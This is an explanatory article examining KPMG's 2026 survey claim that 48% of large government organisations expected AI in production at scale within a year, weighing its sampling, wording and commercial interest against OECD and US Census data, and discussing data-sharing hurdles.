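# KPMG's 2026 finding that 48% of government organisations plan AI at scale within a year

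## The report, who answered it and when

In its *Global tech report 2026: Government and public sector*, KPMG (2026) reported that 48% of the government technology leaders it surveyed expected to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) into production at scale within 12 months. In the same survey, 43% said their AI strategy was funded and supported but they were facing obstacles in scaling it up.

KPMG, an international accounting and consulting network, surveyed 115 people who run technology in large public bodies. They almost certainly answered in 2025, so the year they were forecasting is nearly over.

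### What the words mean

A use case is one specific job that an organisation gives to AI. For example, a benefits office that receives several thousand letters a week might use AI to send each new claim, change of address, medical certificate or complaint to the right team, instead of having clerks read and sort them. Another use case is answering callers' questions about tax.

The office would normally start with a pilot, a limited trial to learn whether the system works, which KPMG also calls a "proof of concept". One team might run the tool for two months on letters that clerks have already sorted, then compare the results. Mistakes do little harm at this stage because the office still uses the clerks' sorting. The tool is in production once the office relies on it for the daily post, and from then on a medical certificate in the wrong tray can hold up somebody's payment. A tool that sorts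 the post in one office out of sixty is in production but not yet "at scale", a term KPMG reserves for the highest of the four adoption stages it offered respondents.

An AI agent does more than sort. In the private-company edition of the same report, KPMG (2026) describes agentic systems as ones that reason, plan, make decisions and carry out complex tasks with limited human supervision. In the benefits office, an agent might read a letter about a house move, open the claimant's file, change the address, work out whether the new rent affects the payment and draft a reply. An agent's mistake may therefore be in the file before anyone looks, whereas a sorting tool's mistake only leaves a letter in the wrong pile for a clerk to find.

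Either tool has to work with the computers the office already owns. Suppose the claims are stored in a legacy system, such as a 1990s database that is expensive to maintain and hard to connect to anything newer. A pilot can usually avoid the database, because someone can copy a batch of scanned letters to a separate machine and nothing has to be written back. In production, the tool must attach every letter to a claim, and if it cannot write to the old database, a clerk has to retype the result. This is one reason a successful pilot is weak evidence that a full roll-out will work.

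### KPMG's interest in the answer

Many legally separate firms share the KPMG brand. They sell audit, tax and advisory services, including technology advice to governments. The network has more than 276,000 partners and employees in 138 countries and territories, according to the press release for its main technology report (KPMG, 2026).

The government report is partly an advertisement for KPMG's advice. Its subtitle is "Partnering for progress", and the first of its five recommendations is that governments build partnerships to obtain the skills, capacity and tools they need. It ends with a page on how KPMG can help. Its three authors, Dean Grandy, Leigh Harris and Geert Criel, all lead public-sector work at KPMG, and the quotations beside the charts are their own. No government official comments on the results. For American readers, KPMG (2026) replaced the closing page with a longer one,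 in which it offers governments help with AI "from strategy through implementation" and mentions more than 15,000 technology professionals. KPMG also promises there to make the most of what clients already own and "not try to sell you something new".

Source Global Research's *Best practice spotlight* (2025) describes how the KPMG network used the 2024 edition. According to this account, KPMG sales teams value the data as a way to open conversations with clients, and KPMG staff use generative AI to test how well possible ideas and questions might resonate in the market. Source Global Research, which advises consultancies on their publications, praises the marketing campaign and thinks other firms should copy it.

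KPMG's commercial interest does not make the percentages false. It is more likely to affect which questions KPMG asks, and which answers it puts on the first page, than how it counts the replies. But both halves of the headline, that public bodies want to move quickly and that they are having trouble doing so alone, suit KPMG as a seller. In its favour, KPMG (2026) also asked in the main report whether organisations can realistically make such large advances in a single year, and answered that this would depend on overcoming several problems of execution.

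### Who the respondents were

The government edition is one of several sector reports that KPMG drew from a worldwide survey. KPMG had published the main results two months earlier, in a report referred to here as the global edition.

| | Government edition | Global edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Respondents | 115 | 2,500 |
| Countries | Not stated | 27 |
| Regions | Not stated | Europe, Middle East and Africa 43%; Asia-Pacific 29%; Americas 28% |
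| Minimum annual revenue | US$1 billion | US$100 million |
| Seniority | Chief information, technology, data, security and AI officers "and others" | Half top executives; the rest directors, vice presidents and senior managers |
| Time of research | Not stated | 2025 |

A revenue threshold is an odd measure for a ministry, which is funded through a budget that parliament approves. KPMG does not explain how it applied the threshold to government bodies. Even so, a US$1 billion threshold should exclude small towns and minor agencies, so the 48% is best read as describing large public bodies.

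KPMG also doesn't say how it found or chose the 115, or break them down by country or type of body. The previous government edition, *Unlocking government's technology future* (KPMG, 2024), had a sample of almost the same size, 118, but showed where respondents came from: 60% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 21% from Asia-Pacific and 19% from the Americas. It also listed nine kinds of public body, including central governments, cities, defence, health systems and public transport, none of which made up more than a fifth of the total. Other sector reports in the 2026 series give some of this detail too. The technology edition (KPMG, 2026) splits its about 155 respondents by region, and the energy edition (KPMG, 2026) gives the number of countries (22) and the number of respondents from each branch of the industry.

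The 48% is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of organisations surveyed. A defence ministry and a city transport authority have different data, rules and reasons for caution, so a sample with more of one kind could produce a very different figure. Readers also can't safely treat a change since 2024 as progress or decline, because the mix may have changed.

Government made up 8% of the global edition's sample, or about 200 people, but the government edition has only 115 respondents. The published figures do not explain the difference. The higher revenue threshold may account for it, though this is an inference and the energy edition is evidence against it. Energy made up 10% of the global sample, or about 250 people, and the energy edition still had 258 respondents after KPMG applied the same US$1 billion threshold. Public bodies may be smaller than energy companies, in which case the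 threshold would exclude more of them. KPMG may also have left out some kinds of public body for other reasons.

Later coverage dropped some of these limits. KPMG (2026) had the government edition on its China website in April, and on 27 April The Tribune in India published *Nearly half of governments to deploy AI at scale* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI. The headline refers to governments, but KPMG asked individuals about their organisations, several of which may belong to the same country. The 48% represents about 55 of 115 respondents, few enough for chance alone to shift the result noticeably. The story also reports that about 40% of technology budgets go on maintenance, whereas KPMG found that 40% of respondents would spend more than 40% of their budgets that way. KPMG's own pages are therefore a better source for citing the survey's figures.

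### When the 12 months end

The year in the headline ends by 31 December 2026, although a reader who saw it in April 2026 would naturally assume it ran to April 2027. KPMG did the research for the global edition in 2025, and 12 months from any day in 2025 end by 31 December 2026. The government edition has no survey dates, but one of its charts shows respondents' technology budgets for the 2025 fiscal year, which fits a 2025 survey. In the global edition, KPMG treats the answers to the same AI question as forecasts for the end of 2026.

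The real deadline may have been earlier still. For its *2026 Annual US Technology Survey*, KPMG (2026) put the identical question about AI adoption to 648 Americans and compared their answers with a worldwide average. It states that fieldwork took place in July and August 2025. If government respondents elsewhere answered in the same weeks, their 12 months ran out around August 2026. KPMG gives those dates for the American sample only, though, and only 4% of that sample, about 26 people, worked in government. The safe reading is the later one, 31 December 2026. (The American report also gives the worldwide base as 2,748 people rather than 2,500. On that base, government's 8% would be about 220, which makes the drop to 115 slightly larger.)

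The forecast can now be checked on either reading, because by early December 2026 a respondent who expected to reach production at scale within the year has either done so or has less than four weeks left.

### The official survey to set beside it

KPMG's respondents forecast their own progress, so checking their forecasts requires figures from another source. The main official one is the *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that collects statistics and compares policies across its members, mostly wealthy democracies. According to the OECD's *Slides from the launch of the Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), from June, the Outlook covers 36 member countries and eight candidates for membership. Germany and the United States, which have two of the largest administrations among the members,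 did not take part in the underlying survey.

The OECD labels the results "2025" because it gathered them in the first half of that year. They describe the period from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re‑usable Data Index*, the working paper that preceded the Outlook. That period ended before KPMG's research year began, so the OECD figures can show roughly where governments stood when KPMG's respondents made their forecast, but not whether it came true.

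The two surveys also count different things. KPMG counts people, each answering for one organisation, while the OECD counts countries. The OECD asks, among other things, whether a government uses AI in each of four areas: internal processes, public services, policymaking, and oversight. It found that 35 of the 36 members (97%) used AI in at least one. A single letter-sorting tool in regular use could be enough for a country to be counted. The OECD result is therefore consistent with fewer than half of KPMG's respondents expecting to reach scale.

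The OECD survey has clear advantages over KPMG's for judging governments. It names its countries, so readers can see which are included and which are missing, and the OECD has no consulting contract to win from the result. Like KPMG's survey, however, it relies on governments' descriptions of themselves. Part of its AI material is also weaker evidence than the rest. The OECD scored some answers for its index of digital government, but it used a separate annex of unscored, descriptive answers for context and examples.

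The OECD analysis is partly encouraging for the benefits office. The OECD lists document classification among the structured administrative tasks to which governments can apply AI with relative ease, and it reports far more use of AI in internal processes than in policymaking. But it also finds that old computer systems, skills shortages and poor access to good data hold adoption back. It adds that few governments measure what their AI achieves, which would be a problem for a sorting tool even where the technology works, and it partly blames this for a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale.

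## What the 48% figure measures

KPMG asked respondents which of several descriptions of AI adoption best fitted their organisation today, and which they expected to fit in 12 months. The 48% is the share who chose the most advanced description for 12 months ahead, compared with 9% who chose it for today.

### The four stages

| Stage | What the organisation has | Today | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
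| Early tests | A few AI pilots, and some ideas about where to use AI | 7% (8) | 1% (1) |
| Many tests | Several pilots and a few isolated use cases in production, but no returns yet | 25% (29) | 7% (8) |
| Some returns | Strategic investment in its core work, with some use cases running across the organisation and returning value | 60% (69) | 44% (51) |
| Top adoption stage | Use cases deployed into production at scale, with returns across several of them | 9% (10) | 48% (55) |

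The short names for the lower three stages are not KPMG's. The numbers in brackets convert its percentages into people, assuming that all 115 respondents answered and counted equally. (Those for today come to 116, so one of the percentages is probably a fraction too high.)

The benefits office could be at any of these stages. It is at the "early tests" stage while it tries the letter-sorting tool on old post and lists other possible jobs for AI. It reaches "many tests" when one branch relies on the tool for its daily post and other teams are trying out a telephone assistant and a fraud check, but nobody can yet show a saving. It reaches "some returns" when most branches use the tool and their clerks have hours free for other work. To reach the top stage, the office needs several such tools in daily use on a large scale, and more than one of them must cover its own costs.

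The description of the top stage requires wide use and returns but sets no threshold for either. KPMG does not say how many users, offices or use cases count as "at scale", so a city transport authority with three tools and a tax agency with two hundred could both choose the top stage in good faith.

"Returns" is a broad term too. In the global edition, KPMG counts cost savings, efficiency, productivity and reduced risk as well as revenue, so a public body can have a return without earning anything. It counts only benefits from the past 12 months. But KPMG gives this definition for a question about digital technology in general, and does not say whether people answering the AI question saw it.

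Some organisations fit none of the four descriptions well. An agency that has given every employee a writing assistant but has never measured the effect has scale without known returns. Another may use one excellent tool in all its offices and have both scale and returns, but only for a single use case. Respondents from such organisations had to pick the nearest answer, and optimistic ones might well have picked the top one.

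In KPMG's US results, 1% of respondents chose a fifth option, "Not implemented". The government chart doesn't include that option, and its four stages account for all respondents. Every government organisation surveyed therefore seems to have been at least testing AI.

### How many organisations would have to move

The 48% presumably includes the ten or so people who said their organisation was already at the top stage. The other 39 percentage points, or about 45 people, would be those whose organisations plan to reach it within a year.

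If no organisation falls back during the year and none climbs more than one stage, all 39 points must come from the 60% that had some returns. Two in three of those organisations would then have to reach the top stage within 12 months.

An even larger share of the organisations below them would have to advance. Once 39 percentage points have left the some-returns stage, 21 remain, but respondents expected that stage to hold 44. The other 23 can only come from the 25% at the many-tests stage, which had several pilots and no returns. About 27 of those 29 organisations would have to get AI running across the organisation, and returning value, in the same year.

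Some respondents may have expected to rise by more than one level. When KPMG asked people in all industries about ten technologies, on a longer scale, 17% expected to rise by two levels or more on average. If some public bodies go straight from running many tests to the top level, fewer of those with some returns need to reach it. Either way, the forecast requires about 68 upward steps in a year for every 100 organisations.

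These steps mainly extend AI that is already in production, although KPMG presents the results under the heading "AI pilots to production". The heading fits the 32% who were at one of the two testing stages. The 60% with some returns already had AI in production and expected to extend it to more work and more places. This makes the forecast more believable in one respect, because these organisations have working systems and staff who have put them into service. Extending a system can still be harder than moving it from pilot to production, because organisations are likely to start with branches whose records are in good order and reach those with the worst records last.

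Most of the 52% who did not expect to reach the top stage within a year (44% of the whole sample) still expected to have some use cases running and returning value. Across the top two stages, 69% of respondents reported value from AI at the time of the survey, and 92% expected it a year later.

### Where the 43% comes from

The 43% who reported roadblocks were answering a different question. It covered ten technologies, one of which was "AI and automation", and asked respondents to describe their organisation's position on each. KPMG's US results list all seven possible answers:

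- no active focus on the technology
- aware of the need, but no action yet
- a strategy in design, with pilots under way
- a vision that lacks funding or executive support
- a funded and supported strategy that is "hitting blocks with scaling-up"
- a funded and supported strategy that is on track
- fully scaled, and still developing

The 43% are the respondents who chose the answer about hitting blocks. That answer covers automation as well as AI, so it is broader than the one behind the 48%. A respondent who mainly had trouble with ordinary software that copies data between forms could have chosen it.

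The other 57% were not necessarily free of trouble. They include anyone whose strategy was on track or fully scaled, but also anyone who had no funding or had not got far enough to meet a problem of scale. The government edition does not give the size of each group. It gives the full set of answers for only one technology, cybersecurity, where 21% reported blocks. Government respondents were about twice as likely to report blocks with AI and automation. Part of the reason may be that cybersecurity work is older; 47% said it was on track or fully scaled.

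KPMG also writes that the challenges of scaling are "increasingly evident in the data", but the 43% figure doesn't show an increase. According to a note in KPMG's US results, the 2025 survey was the first to separate strategies that were hitting blocks from those on track. If, as seems likely, this was true of the questionnaire everywhere, there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so the problem could be growing, shrinking or stable.

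The same person could be in both the 43% and the 48%, because the 43% describes the present and the 48% describes a date a year away. Press and KPMG accounts tend to contrast the two figures as if one group of governments were pressing ahead while another was stuck. Stanley Sum, a technology consultant at KPMG, calls them a "dilemma" in *From modernisation to mission driven transformation*, the firm's web page presenting the report in China.

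The head of technology at a benefits office might have the money to put AI tools into all sixty branches, but tools that cannot yet write to the old claims database. If the supplier has promised a connection by spring, she can truthfully answer that her strategy is funded and hitting blocks, and also that she expects to be at scale in 12 months.

The published percentages don't show how many of the 48% are also among the 43% hitting blocks. The overlap could be anything from none to all of the 49 or 50 people in the 43%. KPMG could settle this by publishing a table of one answer against the other, which would show how far the forecast depends on organisations removing blocks they still face. The cybersecurity answers suggest that respondents often regard blocks as temporary, since the share hitting them falls from 21% today to an expected 12% a year later.

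### AI agents and "strategic innovation"

Another result seems hard to reconcile with the 9%. According to KPMG, nearly eight in ten respondents, or about 90 people, said they were embedding AI agents into workflows, products, services and value streams. Only about ten said their organisation was at the top adoption stage. So at least 80 people reported work on agents, the more demanding kind of AI, while also reporting that their organisation had not reached scale with AI in general.

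The two answers are compatible, because one agent in one workflow is enough to claim that agents are embedded. The benefits office could have an agent handling changes of address for a single team and still be at the stage of running many tests. Unlike the claim about agents, the top stage requires returns and a minimum level of use.

"Embedding" may also overstate what respondents agreed to. In the government edition, a chart of statements about AI and the workforce includes "We are already investing into building agentic AI into our systems". An organisation can agree with that once it has hired a supplier, long before an agent handles a real case. In the global edition, KPMG reports that 88% of respondents are investing in building agentic AI. In a guest essay in the same document, the AI adviser Zack Kass writes that 88% of organisations are "already embedding AI agents". Either two questions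 produced the same percentage or the report describes one answer in two ways. If the government figure also comes from the statement about investing, it is evidence of spending and intent, but little evidence that agents are in use.

The pattern also appears outside government. In KPMG's technology edition, around 90% of respondents from technology companies say they are investing in agents, and about 10% are at the top stage.

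AI agents may have made respondents more reluctant to place their organisations at the top stage today. KPMG (2026) argues in its report on the American results that the rapid move from generative AI to agents has changed what "mature" means and caused organisations to reconsider their strategies. A technology chief who considered a letter-sorting tool advanced in 2024 might have rated it lower a year later because it was not an agent. If the standard changes again, an organisation could carry out all its plans and still not rate itself at the top stage.

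KPMG also found that 84% expect AI to shift within the next year from an efficiency enabler to a "strategic innovation enabler". They think it will help their organisation do new things, as well as do existing things faster and more cheaply. The benefits office, for example, might use AI to find people who are entitled to a payment but have never claimed it, as well as to sort the post in half the time.

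The 84% figure shows optimism more than deployment. It represents about 97 people who foresaw a strategic role for AI within the year, while 55 expected their own organisation to reach the top stage, with AI at scale and delivering returns. At least 42 people therefore foresaw a strategic role for AI without expecting their organisation to reach that stage in the same year. An outsider also could not check at the end of the year whether AI had taken on a strategic role.

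The wording of the survey question is also uncertain. What looks like the same item appears in KPMG's US results as a shift to "revenue-driving innovation". KPMG may have reworded the question for public bodies, or only its description of the answers. Most government services are not meant to raise revenue, so an official who agreed with one version might have rejected the other.

### Common misreadings of the headline

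Of 115 technology leaders in large public bodies, 48% expected their organisation to have AI in production at scale within 12 months, with returns from several uses, and 9% said it had already reached that stage. Most published versions of the finding omit some of these details.

Each respondent answered for a single organisation, so the 48% is a share of government organisations. The most common mistake is to write "nearly half of governments", as KPMG's own page for China does. Nearly half of the world's national governments would be more than 90 countries, but the whole survey, across all industries, covered 27. Even if every public body sampled from one country reached the top stage, this would not show that the country's government had, because the sample might include only two or three of its agencies.

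The verb also changes. KPMG asked where respondents "expect" their organisation to be. In its key findings, it writes that they "say they will be deploying" AI at scale, and Lokmat Times (2026) published an ANI agency story in which organisations "plan to deploy" it. A plan suggests a budget, a timetable and somebody's approval, and the adoption question covered none of these. A chief data officer could expect to reach the top stage because they assume next year's budget will pay for it. Some of the 48% no doubt had firm plans, but the survey does not show how many. The question on the ten technologies does mention funding, and there the 43% had a funded strategy but were still stuck.

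The condition most often left out is return on investment (ROI). KPMG's headline sentence mentions only deploying use cases into production at scale, but the full answer in the chart also includes ROI across multiple use cases. An organisation that puts AI tools in every office by the deadline has not met the forecast unless it can show that several of them save time or money or reduce risk. Counting the AI systems governments use can therefore show whether AI has spread, but confirming the forecast also requires evidence of what those systems return.

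## How far the forecast can be trusted

Chance variation is less of a concern for KPMG's 48% than the other things to check when organisations predict their own progress in a survey. Those are how earlier answers from the same survey turned out, how plans and outcomes compare elsewhere, and whether respondents have reasons to be optimistic.

### Step 1: Work out the sampling error

Suppose that exactly 48% of technology leaders in large public bodies expected to reach the top adoption stage within a year. If KPMG had picked 115 of them at random, it would probably not have got exactly 48%. One draw might give 44% and another 53%. Statisticians measure this chance variation with the standard error, which depends on the share (p) and the number of people (n):

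standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 115) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. Here that is about 9 points, so the true figure would probably lie between 39% and 57%.

For the 9% already at the top stage, the same formula gives a margin of about 5 points, or 4% to 14%. But the formula is unreliable for small shares, because it assumes a symmetrical range and a share cannot fall below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives roughly 5% to 15%.

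The planned rise of 39 points also has a margin of about 9 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. Even at the low end, 30% of these leaders expected to reach the top stage within a year.

All this assumes a random sample, which KPMG does not claim to have drawn. A technology chief with a busy AI programme may be more willing to answer a technology survey than one whose AI work has stalled. If so, the 48% is too high, and surveying 1,000 such volunteers would make it look more precise without correcting it. The 9 points are therefore a minimum. They also cover only what these leaders expected, and those expectations could be wrong even if the sample were perfect.

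### Step 2: Check the record

The results for all industries cover the longest period. KPMG's *Global tech report 2024* (2024) used almost the same four stages, and the global edition shows the old answers beside the new ones.

| Stage, all industries | 2024 | 2025 | Expected by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top adoption stage | 31% | 24% | 68% |
| Some returns | 43% | 50% | 29% |
| Two testing stages together | 26% | 26% | 3% |

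The top stage shrank by 7 points and the stage below it grew by 7, while the testing stages stayed the same size. Respondents then expected the testing stages to almost disappear and the top stage to nearly triple.

With about 2,500 people in each survey, chance would account for a change of only about 2.5 points. Technology firms also went from 20% of the sample to 11%, but that could explain the whole fall only if the share at the top stage were almost 80 points higher in technology firms than in all the others. Respondents may also have become stricter, as KPMG's argument about AI agents implies. Whatever the reason, the only year-on-year change on record is a fall.

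Among organisations not yet at the top stage, 43% in government expected to reach it within the year, compared with 58% across all industries, so government respondents were more cautious by this measure. Government's planned rise looks more extreme as a multiple because it starts from a lower base. The rise from 9% to 48% is more than fivefold, while the rise from 24% to 68% across all industries is less than threefold.

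KPMG's record on this kind of forecast can't be tested directly, because its 2024 question about AI adoption covered only the current stage, not the next 12 months. Two-thirds of government respondents that year did expect to invest in AI and automation within a year, but spending would not show that anything had reached scale. In 2024, 85% of government respondents also told KPMG that they were prioritising emerging technologies over maintaining old ones. In the 2026 government edition, KPMG concluded that most were more focused on maintaining and modernising their systems than on transforming them. The comparison is loose, because different people probably answered and the 2024 figure describes priorities rather than forecasts, but it suggests that stated ambitions in this group run ahead of the work.

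Other forecasts in the 2025 survey cast doubt on whether the AI figure is a considered estimate. Government respondents expected the share with "fully scaled" cybersecurity to rise from 21% to 51% in a year. Across all industries and ten technologies, KPMG found an average expected rise from 11% to 50%. This 39-point rise equals the one planned for AI in government, although the ten technologies include virtual reality and post-quantum cryptography as well as AI. Many respondents may simply have chosen the next level up when asked about next year. On average across the ten technologies, 62% expected to climb exactly one level.

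Early adopters of technology and slow followers also made similar forecasts, with 69% and 65% respectively expecting to reach the top AI stage. The gap should be wider if the forecasts reflected the real state of each programme. Respondents who said the cost of repairing old systems frequently blocked new investment expected bigger advances in technology than those who rarely or never had that problem. KPMG takes this as a sign that some organisations underestimate the problem, though these respondents may have had more room to improve.

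Survey results from early 2026 were also well below the 68%. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries between 19 February and 17 March. Depending on the sector, 18% to 30% said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, and another 3% to 12% had established returns. Even if both groups count as being at the top stage, no sector exceeded 39%. However, the question was worded differently, government was not among the sectors, and more than nine months of 2026 remained.

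### Step 3: Compare plans with outcomes elsewhere

American businesses provide the best evidence on how plans to use AI turn out. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. It sends each survey to 200,000 firms, and about 20,000 reply.

| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months | Used AI about six months later |
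|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% |
| End of 2025 | About 21% | 21.7% |
| Early May 2026 | 20–23% | 25.0% |

The 2025 comparison comes from Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the 21% comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The range for May is the spread of expectations from December to May in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The 2026 outcomes are official figures that Kent Applied, a consultancy, collected on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

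Businesses predicted their use of AI well in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 their use had exceeded their predictions. They had been less accurate at first. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the economists Highfill and Samuels compared the bureau's figures from 2023 to 2026 and found that adoption was slower than expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. According to the trade publication TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Over the whole period, the average gap between predicted and actual use was within 2 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

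Expectations can also give early warning of a change. EIG, an American policy research group, noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024 and that actual use began to grow faster about six months later. This supports KPMG's forecast, because when many organisations say they are about to do more with AI, they often do so.

But the Census Bureau's test is much easier to meet. It counts a firm as a user if the firm used AI once in two weeks, for any purpose and whether or not it saw a return. The benefits office would have counted as a user during its first pilot. Firms also predicted a small change. At the end of 2025, they expected a rise of about 3 percentage points in six months, whereas KPMG's government respondents expected a rise of 39 points in twelve months.

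Large firms are a closer match for KPMG's respondents, and even they adopted AI more slowly than the forecast requires. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), a post by a software developer, charts the bureau's figures by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, a pace of about 15 points a year. For 48% of government organisations to have AI at scale within a year, their share would have to grow more than two and a half times as fast, and AI at scale is a much harder goal than AI use.

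The bureau's surveys also show the risk of vague definitions. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", then broadened the question to "any of its business functions". TechInformed points out that the new wording almost doubled reported use without any firm having to change what it did. (In October 2026, after a presidential order, the bureau also replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Use stood at 24.6% in the last survey before then, so the new term did not cause the autumn rise.) KPMG's phrase "at scale" is at least as open to respondents' interpretation.

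Direct evidence on public technology projects is weaker. KPMG's 2024 government edition cites a survey that its UK firm commissioned from the research company Forrester. Only 17% of UK public-sector leaders called their latest digital transformation completely successful. The survey does not show what they had expected beforehand, so it cannot measure optimism. The 17% may also leave out projects that met all but one of their aims, since it counts only those called completely successful. Similarly, an organisation that reaches scale in month 15 will still have missed the forecast's 12-month deadline.

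### Step 4: Ask who is answering

KPMG asked technology chiefs to rate programmes that many of them run. In the global edition, 80% of top executives said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, but only 68% of senior technology managers said the same. Chance would explain a gap of no more than 6 or 7 points, not 12, even if those managers are just the 9% of the sample ranked "senior manager", about 225 people.

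The gap may mean that the executives were exaggerating, or that they had written a clear strategy that nobody had explained to the managers. Either explanation weakens a forecast about scale, because managers have to carry out the strategy. In the benefits office, the technology chief may be counting on the supplier's promised connection, while the manager in charge of installation knows that a third of the branches still keep paper files. KPMG's government respondents include many chief officers, so their forecast may be more optimistic than one from the people doing the installation. KPMG could test this by publishing the 12-month forecast by respondents' rank.

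The government respondents also rated their organisations highly in general. In the government edition, 89% described themselves as innovators or fast followers in adopting technology, which would leave few average or slow adopters. Yet only 9% placed their use of AI at the top stage.

The returns in KPMG's definition are also partly a matter of opinion. Across all industries, 74% reported business value from AI and 55% said they struggled to demonstrate that value to others, so at least 29% said both.

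Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, which is a further reason for caution. He says this possibility needs more research, and he attributes most of the difference between American surveys to the kinds of firms and people they cover.

Executives elsewhere also expect AI to do more than it has so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Yet on average, the executives surveyed predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives may be right, but their own experience gave them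 little basis for the prediction.

### The case for the forecast

AI became much cheaper and more capable during 2026, after KPMG's respondents had answered. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a general-purpose technology usually improves and gets cheaper first, then firms invest and adopt it widely, and measurable productivity gains come later. A job that was too expensive or unreliable for AI when an office made its plans may have become practical before the year ended.

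The American figures show such an acceleration. Business use of AI rose by about 2 points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, and by about 5 points in the following five months. Respondents in 2025 could not have known this, and a forecast that was too optimistic when they made it could still come true. However, better models in the summer of 2026 might not lead to wide use in a public body until its next budget, and KPMG's definition requires returns as well as wide use.

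Respondents put only 9% of government organisations at the top stage, compared with 24% across all industries. Starting late helps in one way, because public bodies can buy tools that others have already tested. The low figure also suggests that respondents were honest, since people determined to flatter their organisations would probably have reported a higher one. The low base leaves room for a large rise, but public bodies still need the money, staff and data to achieve it.

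Each of the comparisons above implies a different result for government after 12 months:

| If government's top-stage share... | Result |
|---|---|
| changed in proportion to the all-industry share from 2024 to 2025 | 7% |
| grew as fast as AI use in large US firms during 2026 | About 24% |
| achieved the same part of its planned growth as US firms did in 2023 | About 30% |
| matched its plan, as US firms' use of AI did in 2025 | 48% |

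These comparisons are rough. The 7% depends on a single year in which the sample changed, and the 48% holds only if the forecast is as accurate as answers to the Census Bureau's much easier question. The two middle figures are more plausible, although they too come from private firms, which had to use AI but didn't have to show a return on it. For planning, it is better to assume that between a quarter and a third of large public bodies reached the top stage than that half did.

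## Joining up data and replacing old systems

An AI pilot can run on one cleaned copy of an organisation's data, but a full service usually needs live data from several departments. Before the benefits office's trial, someone could throw out unreadable scans and correct sorting mistakes in the copied letters. The set of letters did not change during the trial, and because the office owned them, no other department had to approve their use.

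Now suppose the office wants an AI agent to handle changes of address from start to finish. The agent needs the claim from the office's own database, the new address from the population register, earnings from the tax authority and the rent from the housing department. People move house and change jobs every day, so a month-old copy of this data is of little use. Each source has a different owner, and nobody has cleaned the records before the agent uses them. If the link to the housing department fails one morning, the agent has to stop or calculate payments from old rents.

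According to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, governments without strong data governance across organisations would largely have to limit AI to small experiments and pilots. Data governance means the rules and responsibilities for collecting, sharing and using data. The OECD also cites work by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that data problems were a main cause of failed AI projects.

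### KPMG's evidence on data

In the government edition, 37% of respondents said their organisation's data management was highly mature. A third said they were still designing their data and analytics strategy or were short of funds for it. But 59% expected their data and analytics budgets to grow, many by more than 10%.

These answers do not fit well with the forecast. Only 37% claimed mature data management, but 48% expected to be at the top adoption stage within a year, so at least a dozen people expected to have AI at scale without yet claiming that. Mature data management is not enough by itself either, since more than 30 people claimed it while placing their organisation below the top stage.

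KPMG also asked which of ten data improvements would be most critical to the organisation's goals over the next 12 months. Data security came first with 14%, followed by training employees to use data tools with 12%. Interoperability, which KPMG describes as dealing with data silos and poor integration, got 10%. Yet KPMG's foreword describes governments struggling to integrate data across departments, and one of its five recommendations is to break down silos.

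The ranking is too flat to show which problem matters most. If the 115 respondents had picked among the ten options at random, each option would have received about 10%, with chance typically spreading the results between about 5% and 15%. KPMG's ten results all lie between 8% and 14%, and only about seven people separate first place from last. Respondents worried about fragmentation could have chosen "data accessibility" (10%) or "data governance" (8%) instead of interoperability.

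The OECD explains more clearly why departments fail to share data. Some rules forbid sharing, and officials cannot interpret others. Approvals can take months. Less often, a government has given up the right to reuse its own data by signing a contract with a company. Even where the law allows sharing, departments' systems may store data in incompatible formats.

Thirty of 36 OECD countries provide guidance on data-sharing standards within the public sector, but only 64% report on data quality, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD warns ‘institutional incoherence’ is undermining members’ digital ambitions*. Only two-thirds of countries told the OECD that their public bodies had widely adopted systems for exchanging data.

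### List the datasets

The first job is to write down every dataset the service will need, who holds it, how often it changes and how far back it goes. A team can limit the list to what one use case needs, which might take a few weeks, or the organisation can catalogue everything it holds. The short list is enough for one tool, but a full catalogue is worth the effort when several tools will use the same records, as they probably will in any organisation aiming for KPMG's top stage.

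Estonia requires public bodies to describe all their databases in a national catalogue called RIHA, according to the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*. Staff starting a new project can look up which databases exist before contacting another department.

The list should include paper records, because some of the data a service needs may exist only in filing cabinets. Some may never have been collected. The list should also include unofficial records, such as a spreadsheet in which one branch corrects known mistakes in the main database. This step is complete only if the team finds such spreadsheets before the tool goes live.

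### Establish the legal basis

A department may not be allowed to use data that another part of the state holds. Permission to copy old letters for a trial does not necessarily cover using live tax records to change somebody's payment.

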